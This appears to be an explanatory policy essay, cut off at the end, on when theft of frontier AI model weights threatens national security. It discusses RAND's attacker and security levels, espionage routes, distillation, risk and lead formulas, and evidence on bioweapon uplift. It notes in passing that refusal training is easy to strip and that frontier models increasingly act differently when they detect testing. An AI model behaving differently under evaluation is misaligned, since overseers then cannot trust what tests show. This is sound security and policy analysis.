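# When the theft of a frontier AI model becomes a national security problem

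## What weight theft is and who could carry it out

Weight theft is the copying of a closed AI model's weights without permission from the company that trained it. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they contain nearly all of its abilities. In the largest models, they take up terabytes of storage. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Theft isn't a concern for open-weight models because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Most of the debate about theft concerns closed frontier models, which are the most capable closed models at a given time.

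Any such theft costs the developer money. Some researchers and officials now argue that certain thefts would also harm a state's security, because the thief might be a rival government, or might use the model to make weapons or break into networks. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND wrote that developers had always had a commercial motive to protect their models, and that worry about what future models could do was adding a public one. Whether a theft harms the public as well as the developer depends first on what the thief gets.

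### What a copy gives a thief, and what it lacks

A language model turns a piece of text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights through many layers, and calculates a probability for each possible next token, a fragment of text about three-quarters of a word long. Training adjusts the weights until those probabilities are good. It takes a great deal of text, a staff of researchers and, for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, computation that would have kept a single specialised chip busy for thousands of years. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less.

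RAND listed only two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is enough chips to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under five dollars for three-quarters of a million words. The other is the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's layers. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, because many engineers need to know it, one of them could memorize it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weight file.

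Stealing a model's weights frees the thief from most of the developer's safeguards. When a customer uses a closed model, the developer can filter requests, check accounts and watch for abuse on its own machines. A stolen copy keeps only the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is easy to remove with a little further training on chosen examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, compares stolen weights to published ones in this respect, except that the thief would have the more capable model and face none of the legal or reputational pressure that restrains a company. The developer also cannot recall or patch the stolen copy.

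A stolen copy of the weights gives the thief much less than the laboratory has. A small team of hackers could do a lot with modest hardware, but serving millions of people, or running very large numbers of automated workers, takes data centres full of chips. This limits China, the state that American officials worry about most. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The thief also needs engineers who can keep a model of that size running on whatever chips are available, without help from the people who built the model.

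A copy of the weights does not include most of the knowledge needed to build the next model. The weights are the result of training and do not contain the training data, the code or any record of failed experiments. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that a thief can use stolen weights at once, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief goes on to build. They acknowledge that the distinction is blurred, since someone who studies the weights can recover some of the techniques behind them. A stolen model also loses its competitive value quickly. Better methods have increased effective computing power about threefold each year, and the computing power used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year on top of that. An old model can still do whatever harm it could do on the day of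 the theft, but it will soon fall behind the frontier.

### Distillation and stolen methods

Weight theft is easy to confuse with distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A rival can distill a closed model by asking it a large number of questions and training on the answers. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but has its own weights, and the rival needs chips and a decent model to start from. The rival doesn't need to break in, because it can get the answers through the same access that customers use. In September 2026, three American agencies accused China-based companies of this practice (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

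Sources differ on whether weight theft includes distillation. RAND counted distillation among the ways of attacking a model's weights, alongside bribery and software exploits, because its study covered "mimicry" as well as copying. But the defences against distillation have little in common with those against copying. Guards and encryption around the weight file do not prevent distillation, so developers limit how many queries each account can make and look for suspicious patterns in them.

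The theft of research methods is in some ways harder to prevent than the theft of weights. Weights fill a file of several terabytes, which is slow to move and has a known location. A method may be a few lines of code or a single idea, and it sits in documents, chat messages and the memory of staff. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that some of the field's most important ideas could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. But such an idea is of little use to a group that lacks the chips and engineers to act on it. Almost anyone with modest computing power can get some use out of stolen weights, at least if the model is not too large for their machines.

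### The commercial loss

Published training costs lag behind the newest models. RAND quoted reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures may understate what a thief avoids paying, because the cost of one training run excludes the work that led up to it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on the final run for its V3 model and noted that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared that figure with analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

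Developers earn this money back by selling access to a model that nobody else can sell. After a theft the company still has its model, but a competitor could offer the same abilities for little more than the cost of running the chips. Chinese developers' revenue gives a rough idea of what exclusivity is worth, because most of them publish the weights of their best models. The six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and 80,000 Hours attributes this partly to the difficulty of charging for a model that anyone can download. Their smaller audiences and more limited supply of chips also contribute to the gap.

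The loss from a theft is merely commercial when a competitor avoids spending hundreds of millions of dollars on development and then takes some of the victim's customers. The loss is large, but it falls on one company and its investors.

### Who could do it

RAND's study is still the usual reference on who might steal weights and how. Its researchers interviewed about thirty people from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. Some are ordinary, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others are espionage methods, such as bribing an employee, placing an agent among job candidates or tampering with a supplier's equipment. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover.

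The researchers then sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) to match each. The resources in the table are roughly the maximum for an operation in each category.

| Attackers | Resources for one operation | Examples | Matching security level, with some of its measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: multifactor login, access logs |
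| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; stronger groups on low-priority attacks | SL2: weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3: staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying; insider-threat programme |
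| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state infrastructure | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defence |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, skills years ahead of public knowledge | The handful of operations that such states rank highest | SL5: weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

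Insiders are in the same row as crime syndicates because stopping them takes similar effort, even though an employee may have no hacking skill. SL2 offers no protection against insiders, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its matching attackers, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and that companies would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

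The scale is based on expert opinion, and the experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale is most useful as a common vocabulary, and it is a better guide to the cost of protection than to the odds that a given theft will succeed.

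A state might find theft attractive because it could cost much less than training a model. An OC4 operation with the full $10 million budget would cost about a twentieth of the reported bill for training Gemini Ultra, and the most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. The actual cost may be lower, since intelligence services reuse tools they have already paid for. States can mount operations of this kind against well-defended targets. Chinese hackers have breached Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* recounts. The telecommunications breach was bad enough that US officials advised Americans to switch to encrypted messaging.

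Some AI security specialists think companies cannot meet this threat alone. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, though a deterrence strategy is among the recommendations that would bring those firms the least direct business.

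### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light between then and October 2026. However, RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

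The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred, because copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of top-level state operations they know about never become public. However, a government that widely used a stolen frontier model would risk exposing the theft, and nobody has publicly produced evidence of such use.

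There is better evidence that attackers can get close. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers from a company called Hacktron broke into the ChatGPT accounts of some members of OpenAI's user forum in late July 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.8, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to find flaws in the forum's third-party software, but failed to exploit them with it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night, and by the next day the researchers had broken in. Some of the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees and had links to internal company email. The researchers wanted a reward for reporting the flaw, and user accounts are far from the weights, but stealing credentials is a standard first step on RAND's list.

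The hack took less than three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News that it would have taken him two to three months alone and without AI. If his untested guess is even roughly right, the headcounts and budgets in the 2024 categories are out of date, and a small group can now attempt what used to take a larger one. RAND had warned that its estimates described what was feasible at the time and might change substantially.

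None of this settles which models need the strongest protection. RAND wrote that its security levels do not in themselves imply how much security a developer ought to have. Its study covered only models whose weights are critical to secure, and it gave danger to the public as one reason why weights might be critical. If an intelligence service stole a model that was slightly better than its rivals at answering customer complaints, the developer would lose a great deal of money but the state would lose very little. The rest of the argument depends on what a model must be able to do before its theft concerns the state.

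## Two tests: how dangerous the model is and how far ahead it is

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for Silicon Valley, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask for details of how they protect their model weights and for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach them. According to Alper's Reuters story, published in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Khanna was concerned that all of humanity could be in danger if a hostile non-state actor stole an advanced model's weights, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI with a single click if China stole them.

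Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. According to the committee's Democrats, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had already told the committee in April that the country could not protect its AI models' weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them.

Khanna's two reasons correspond to two tests for when a theft concerns the state. The absolute hazard test is whether the stolen model could cause grave harm, regardless of who else has a similar one. The relative advantage test is how much the theft narrows the gap between the thief's state and the victim's. A model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent would meet the hazard test even if five countries had one like it. A model without that ability could still meet the advantage test if it were a year ahead of anything the thief's state could build.

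Officials often rely on the advantage test alone. In April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published nine letters to technology companies, asking whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they would tell the government about a threat. The stated reason was AI's importance to American national security and economic leadership.

### The harm that a theft adds

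Absolute hazard is the simpler test because it depends only on what the model can do, but it is a poor guide to how much difference a theft makes. Suppose a criminal group steals a model that can write working malware, a week after another company published one that does it equally well. The group could have downloaded the published model for free, so the theft makes almost nobody less safe.

The same problem arose in the debate over open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging these models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what closed models and older technology already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, lists the six steps of this analysis: specifying the threat, estimating how much of it exists without open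 models, examining existing defences, giving evidence of the risk the published weights add, considering how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and stating the assumptions and uncertainties.

These steps also apply to weight theft, except that a theft, unlike a release, gives the model to one group instead of everyone. The analyst therefore has to estimate what that group would do with the model and how likely it is to sell or publish its copy.

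Subtracting the risk that exists anyway leads to a simple formula for the harm that a theft adds:

Added harm = (p₁ − p₀) × H × T ÷ 12

Here p₁ is the yearly chance of a particular misuse if the theft happens, and p₀ is the yearly chance if it doesn't. H is the harm the misuse would do. T is the number of months until anyone can download an equally capable model, and dividing by 12 converts it to years.

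Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft raises the chance of misuse from 0.5% to 2% a year, and that an equally capable open model appears 4 months later. The theft adds 1.5 percentage points a year for a third of a year, or 0.5 percentage points in all. If the misuse would kill 100,000 people, the theft adds 500 expected deaths.

The formula stops counting after T months because by then the thief could have obtained an equal model without stealing one. At that point p₀ has risen to equal p₁, and the danger that remains is no longer due to the theft.

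In 2025, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called this waiting period an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a leading developer first builds a model with some dangerous ability and ends when models with that ability are widely available. She argued that governments can't keep such abilities scarce for long and should use the buffer to strengthen society's defences. Software companies, for example, could fix the flaws that a new model can find.

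A theft ends the buffer for one group before the defences are ready. T is what remains of the buffer on the day of the theft, so a thief gains the most by taking a model before its release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. A thief who took it on 24 February would have had six weeks more than one who waited for the announcement.

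Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in a 2023 paper why the buffer closes. As chips and training methods improve, any given ability becomes cheaper to build and more groups can afford it, which they called the access effect. The same improvements let the best-funded developers build stronger models with the money they already spend, which they called the performance effect. The access effect limits T in the hazard formula. The performance effect helps the leaders stay ahead while everyone else reaches the leaders' earlier level.

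Almost nobody has real numbers to put in the formula. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was too thin to show how much open models added to the risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also argues for measuring marginal risk, and reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Testing is becoming harder too, because frontier models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

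Marginal risk can also miss danger that builds up gradually. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the best freely available one, each theft or release adds only a little risk, and the total can rise a long way without any single step seeming worth preventing. Protecting every model above a set level of ability avoids this problem, which is the best argument for using absolute hazard on its own.

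### The lead that a theft erases

Calculating relative advantage requires a measure of how capable models are. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the ability score that best predicts its results. This allows models tested on different benchmarks to be compared on one scale. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about 158.

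Suppose that the best American models gain r points a month, and that the thief's state is L months behind and improving at the same rate. Its own best model is then rL points worse than the American one, and stealing the American model gives it those rL points at once. The stolen model doesn't improve, however, while the thief's own models do. After one month the theft is worth only r(L − 1) points. After L months the thief's engineers have built something just as good, and the theft is worth nothing. On a graph, the gain is a triangle of height rL and length L, so the total is:

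Total gain = ½ × r × L²

The unit is the point-month, which means being one index point better off for one month.

This example uses an r of 1.25 points a month, or 15 a year, which is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. If L is 4 months, the thief gains 5 points on the first day and 10 point-months in total. If L is 6.5 months, the thief gains about 8 points on the first day and about 26 point-months in total. The total is more than two and a half times as large with the longer lag because the formula squares L. In the hazard formula, the added harm grows only in proportion to T.

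On these assumptions, Khanna's remark about a single click is true only on the day of the theft. The American lead falls to zero that day, then grows again because American developers keep improving their models while the thief still has only the one it stole. After L months, the lead is back to its original size.

With L at 4 months, a thief that could steal every new model would stay 5 points better off for as long as its access lasted. That adds up to 60 point-months a year, compared with 10 from a single theft. On the advantage test, long, undetected intrusions of the kind RAND described are therefore more worrying than the theft of any one model.

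The formula assumes that the thief has enough chips to run the model on a large scale, and China may not have enough. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027.

The formula also assumes that the thief doesn't use the stolen model to speed up its own research. If it did, it could keep part of the gain after L months. A lack of chips makes the formula's answer too high, while faster research makes it too low, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. An index point also has no fixed military or economic value. The formula is therefore much more useful for comparing thefts than for deciding whether a particular theft is serious.

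### How far behind the followers are

The two formulas use different lags. T is the time until anyone can download an equal model, and L is the time until the thief's own state builds one. If that state builds an equal model and keeps it closed, L falls to zero but T doesn't change.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest index score so far, found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better, and counted the days since then.

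"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. The index scores have margins of error, so Epoch's researchers recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. They treated an open model as having caught up even if it came out ahead in only 5% of the recalculations. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

The gap in points supports the longer figure. Open models were 8 points behind on average over the same period, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to gain that much. Epoch also says its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their most capable models. Six or seven months is probably a better value for T than four, and it would raise the added risk in the example above from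 0.5 to about 0.8 percentage points.

According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the best Chinese models, downloadable or not, score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. The podcast does not explain the method in more detail, but this lag is close to Epoch AI's average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months over that period.

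The difference between four months and six and a half comes mostly from the method. Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models in Epoch's data for early 2026, including Kimi K2.6 from the start-up Moonshot, so China as a whole cannot have been further behind than those models.

Estimates for single models vary much more because they depend on the choice of tests. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model, in July 2026. Using an index from the company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 calculated that the model was about a month and a half behind the American frontier. The lag was about five months on a preliminary score for Epoch's index. Short coding problems and tests of AI agents make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability.

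Government evaluators have published similar figures. In April, the US standards agency NIST put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, Inc. Russia reports. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap for the leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

These general figures don't determine T for a particular danger. The hazard formula depends on the date when an open model matches the stolen one at the dangerous task, and a model can catch up in one field while trailing in others. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, but scaling01 points out that none of them covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry.

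Some comparisons measure the gap in benchmark scores, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast those scores rise. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% in October, against about 15% earlier in the year. The analysis used a benchmark called LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. A percentage gap tends to shrink as the leaders approach full marks, even if the followers are no closer to them in ability.

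The trend had turned by late November, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware estimated that the lag could reach nine months, because Washington had tightened the rules on renting out chips in Asian data centres and American developers had made distillation harder.

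A lag of nine months would make a theft worth about 51 point-months, nearly twice as much as a lag of six and a half. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours think China would be about 13 months behind if computing power alone determined the lag, which would make a theft worth about 106 point-months. Measures that keep a rival further behind therefore also increase what it stands to gain by stealing weights. The companies' security has to improve along with chip controls, though this isn't an argument against the controls.

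All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A thief's gain depends instead on how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current position. The two times are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but they differ if the leader is speeding up.

By scaling01's trendlines, the backward-looking gap between the United States and China was about six months in July 2026. The forward-looking gap was much longer for Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score at 161 on Epoch's index and projected that Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a margin of error of about nine to 14 months. Separate trendlines for Moonshot and Z.ai, the fastest-improving Chinese developers, gave a gap of a little under nine months.

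Suppose China had stolen Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 that same day, with a score of about 150. The theft would have gained China 11 points at first, and the gain would have faded over 11 months, for a total of about 60 point-months. That is six times the total for a four-month lag. This is one analyst's projection, and it relies on an estimated score for a model that Epoch had not rated, but it suggests that stealing a model at the frontier could be worth much more than the average lag implies.

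### Where the two tests disagree

The two tests have the same result when a model is both dangerous and far ahead, or neither. The table also shows the other combinations.

| | Rival states already have an equal model | Rival states are many months behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Could cause grave harm** | Theft by a rival state changes little. Theft by a terrorist or criminal group adds danger, unless an equal open-weight model exists. | Both tests are met, and theft by almost any hostile group concerns the state. |
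| **Could not cause grave harm** | The loss is commercial, whoever the thief is. | Theft by a rival state narrows the lead. Theft by criminals is a commercial loss. |

If American and Chinese companies each had a closed model that could help a small group engineer a dangerous virus, Chinese spies who copied the American model would hardly change the balance between the two states. But a terrorist group that copied it would gain an ability that no freely available model could give it, even though China already had a similar model. The stolen copy would be redundant only if an open-weight model were equally capable.

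A model could be far better than any Chinese one at designing engines or planning supply routes, yet have no special skill in weapons or hacking. If a criminal group stole it, the group could sell it or use it to undercut the developer, but the state would have little reason to care. To a rival government, the same model would be worth the full ½rL², at least if that government had the chips to use it.

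Under the hazard test, the main thieves to worry about are therefore terrorists, criminals, reckless insiders and small hostile states without much of an AI industry, none of whom could build such a model themselves. Under the advantage test, the main concern is a rival power with its own data centres and engineers, which for American officials means China. The result of this test depends on who the thief is, and index points don't measure that, since an ally that stole the same model would gain just as many.

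The tests also lead to different security requirements. RAND's SL3 would keep out many of the criminals and insiders who matter most for absolute hazard, but a developer worried about relative advantage needs SL4 or SL5. In practice the two concerns overlap, because a state could pass its copy to an armed group it supports or lose it to another thief. If an employee posted the weights online, the theft would meet both tests, because every criminal group and rival state could get the model.

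The hazard test has a natural threshold, at least in principle, because a model either can or can't give effective help with a particular weapon. Relative advantage is a matter of degree, and it is unclear how large a loss should count. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough. Nobody she spoke to had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better.

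David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, took that view when he said the country was only six to nine months ahead and every month counted. If every month counts, the theft of almost any frontier model is a matter of national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a narrower reason for caring about the lead. He argues that democracies can slow AI development for safety's sake only by as much as they are ahead of authoritarian states. By that reasoning, a theft that cut the lead by six months would also give American developers six months less to be careful.

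Qian thinks much of the anxiety is psychological, since evaluations over the past year have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones. The chairmen behind a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) are more alarmed. They describe China's open-weight models as near the frontier and attribute much of the apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models. If the models are that close, L is short, and a single stolen model is worth less to China. But if the chairmen are also right about extraction, the lag is short only because the copying continues, and better defences against distillation would make the weights worth stealing again.

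## Uplift towards chemical and biological weapons

Chemical and biological weapons are the usual example in arguments about absolute hazard, because they could let a small group do harm that otherwise takes an army. The argument for treating a model's theft as a security matter on these grounds is that few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and a capable model can supply some of it. The developer's safeguards keep most of that help from its customers, but stealing the weights removes the safeguards, so the thief gets all the help the model can give.

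There is good evidence that a theft would remove the safeguards. It is much less certain that the model's help would bring anyone close to a working weapon. How much it would help depends on who uses the model and whether the weapon already exists.

### What the safeguards hold back

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that run on identical weights. Anthropic's test report, the *System Card* (2026), explains how they differ. Fable 5 is on general sale, and separate programs called classifiers screen its conversations for dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. When a classifier detects one of these topics, Anthropic's app passes the request to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 runs without some of the classifiers, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it. Because the weights are identical, anyone who copied those of Fable 5 would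 also have Mythos 5.

Anthropic ran many of its weapons-related tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. A thief who removed that training from a stolen model would have roughly the same thing.

Safeguards also let the developer see who is asking. In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. According to WDBO, an Orlando radio station, the cases included unnamed actors who wanted help with research that could have led to biological weapons. Apart from one distillation case, none of the incidents involved Fable or Mythos models. The report is evidence that some people seek this kind of help and that the developer notices at least some of them.

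The safeguards have had gaps even without a theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, but the easier it is to get round a model's safeguards, the less a thief gains by stealing the weights.

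### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is currently the main obstacle to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could do the work without recruiting one.

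Developers apply the lower label as a precaution. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model while acknowledging that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold. OpenAI likewise rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it could not rule this out. These ratings are good evidence of the developers' concern, but weaker evidence that the models would help anyone succeed.

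The lower threshold also no longer separates frontier models from the rest. Anthropic (2026) treats even Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model for high-volume work, as CB-1. It first released a model with the matching safeguards in May 2025. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six or seven months, they passed that model's general capabilities long ago. The gap in biology may be different, but if it is similar, a thief could get much of the same help with known weapons from a model that anyone can download.

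### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

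Together, the five tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and let them choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

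The AI group did better on some of the smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

After seeing how few people finished the central sequence, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true figure according to the statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI could therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. For the central sequence the estimate was about 1.3, even though the internet group had one more success, because the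 statistical model also took account of the tasks at which the AI group did better. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing the data.

The trial could easily have missed a useful amount of help from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without it and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

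The results can be put into the hazard formula with the same invented figures as before. If the yearly chance of an attack were 0.5% without a theft, an uplift of 1.4 times would raise it to 0.7%. If an equally capable open model appeared six months after the theft and an attack killed 100,000 people, the theft would add 100 expected deaths, or about 400 at the top of the interval. This calculation assumes that the chance of an attack rises in proportion to success in the laboratory, which nobody has shown, but it suggests that a modest uplift could matter when the possible harm is very large.

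The trial resembles a theft more closely than most research on AI misuse does, because the models ran without their safety classifiers. However, it used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and added GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with a 2026 model.

### Trials with 2026 models

Anthropic has tested its 2026 models with human participants, but the participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The groups were also small.

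| Exercise | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack scenario, Mythos 5 | Five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user | Teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages; every plan had critical gaps |
| New chemical agent, Mythos 5 | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift; plans looked plausible on paper but faced unsolved problems of scale |
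| Defence against a crop disease, Mythos 5 | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert; three teams included specialists in plant disease | Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams |
| Same crop exercise, Mythos 5.1 | Five such pairs, two of them with specialists | Specialists slightly ahead; graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |

The crop exercise produced the strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2. The teams had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered disease, a harmless task that requires some of the same rare expertise as developing a weapon. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team tried the task without the model. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so one unusually good pair could change the ranking. That may be why the specialists lost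 in June and narrowly won when Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was "near the border" of CB-2 but had not crossed it. The model rarely produced ideas that the testers considered new. It carried on with plans even after noticing flaws in them, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. The company still thought that Mythos 5 could speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially improve its chances of developing a new weapon.

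In June it extended Fable 5's classifiers to cover much of biology research. It said the existing safeguards were no longer sufficient, given the danger from "well-resourced malicious actors", according to HLTH (2026), a health-industry site.

The later models have not changed that judgement. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed about how much it helped. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale of zero to four. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models the top score, which means world-leading expertise. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5, released in September, also falls short of CB-2, but kept the broader limits on biology research for it.

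All of these are a developer's tests of its own products, and Anthropic also set the thresholds. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi objects that the company has rewritten its threshold for novel weapons to count only substitution for scarce experts. He thinks substitution is a reasonable main concern but worries about ignoring other kinds of help.

The wording of CB-2 matters a great deal when the thief is a state. A government that already employs the specialists does not need a substitute for them, but it would benefit if they worked faster. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can probably speed up their work, but this kind of help does not count towards CB-2.

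### Whether laboratory skill is the bottleneck

The main objection to this argument is that most would-be attackers are stopped by a lack of materials, equipment and practical skill rather than a lack of knowledge. People usually learn the practical skill by working beside someone who already has it. On this view, a stolen model gives its new owner excellent advice but very little of what else an attack requires.

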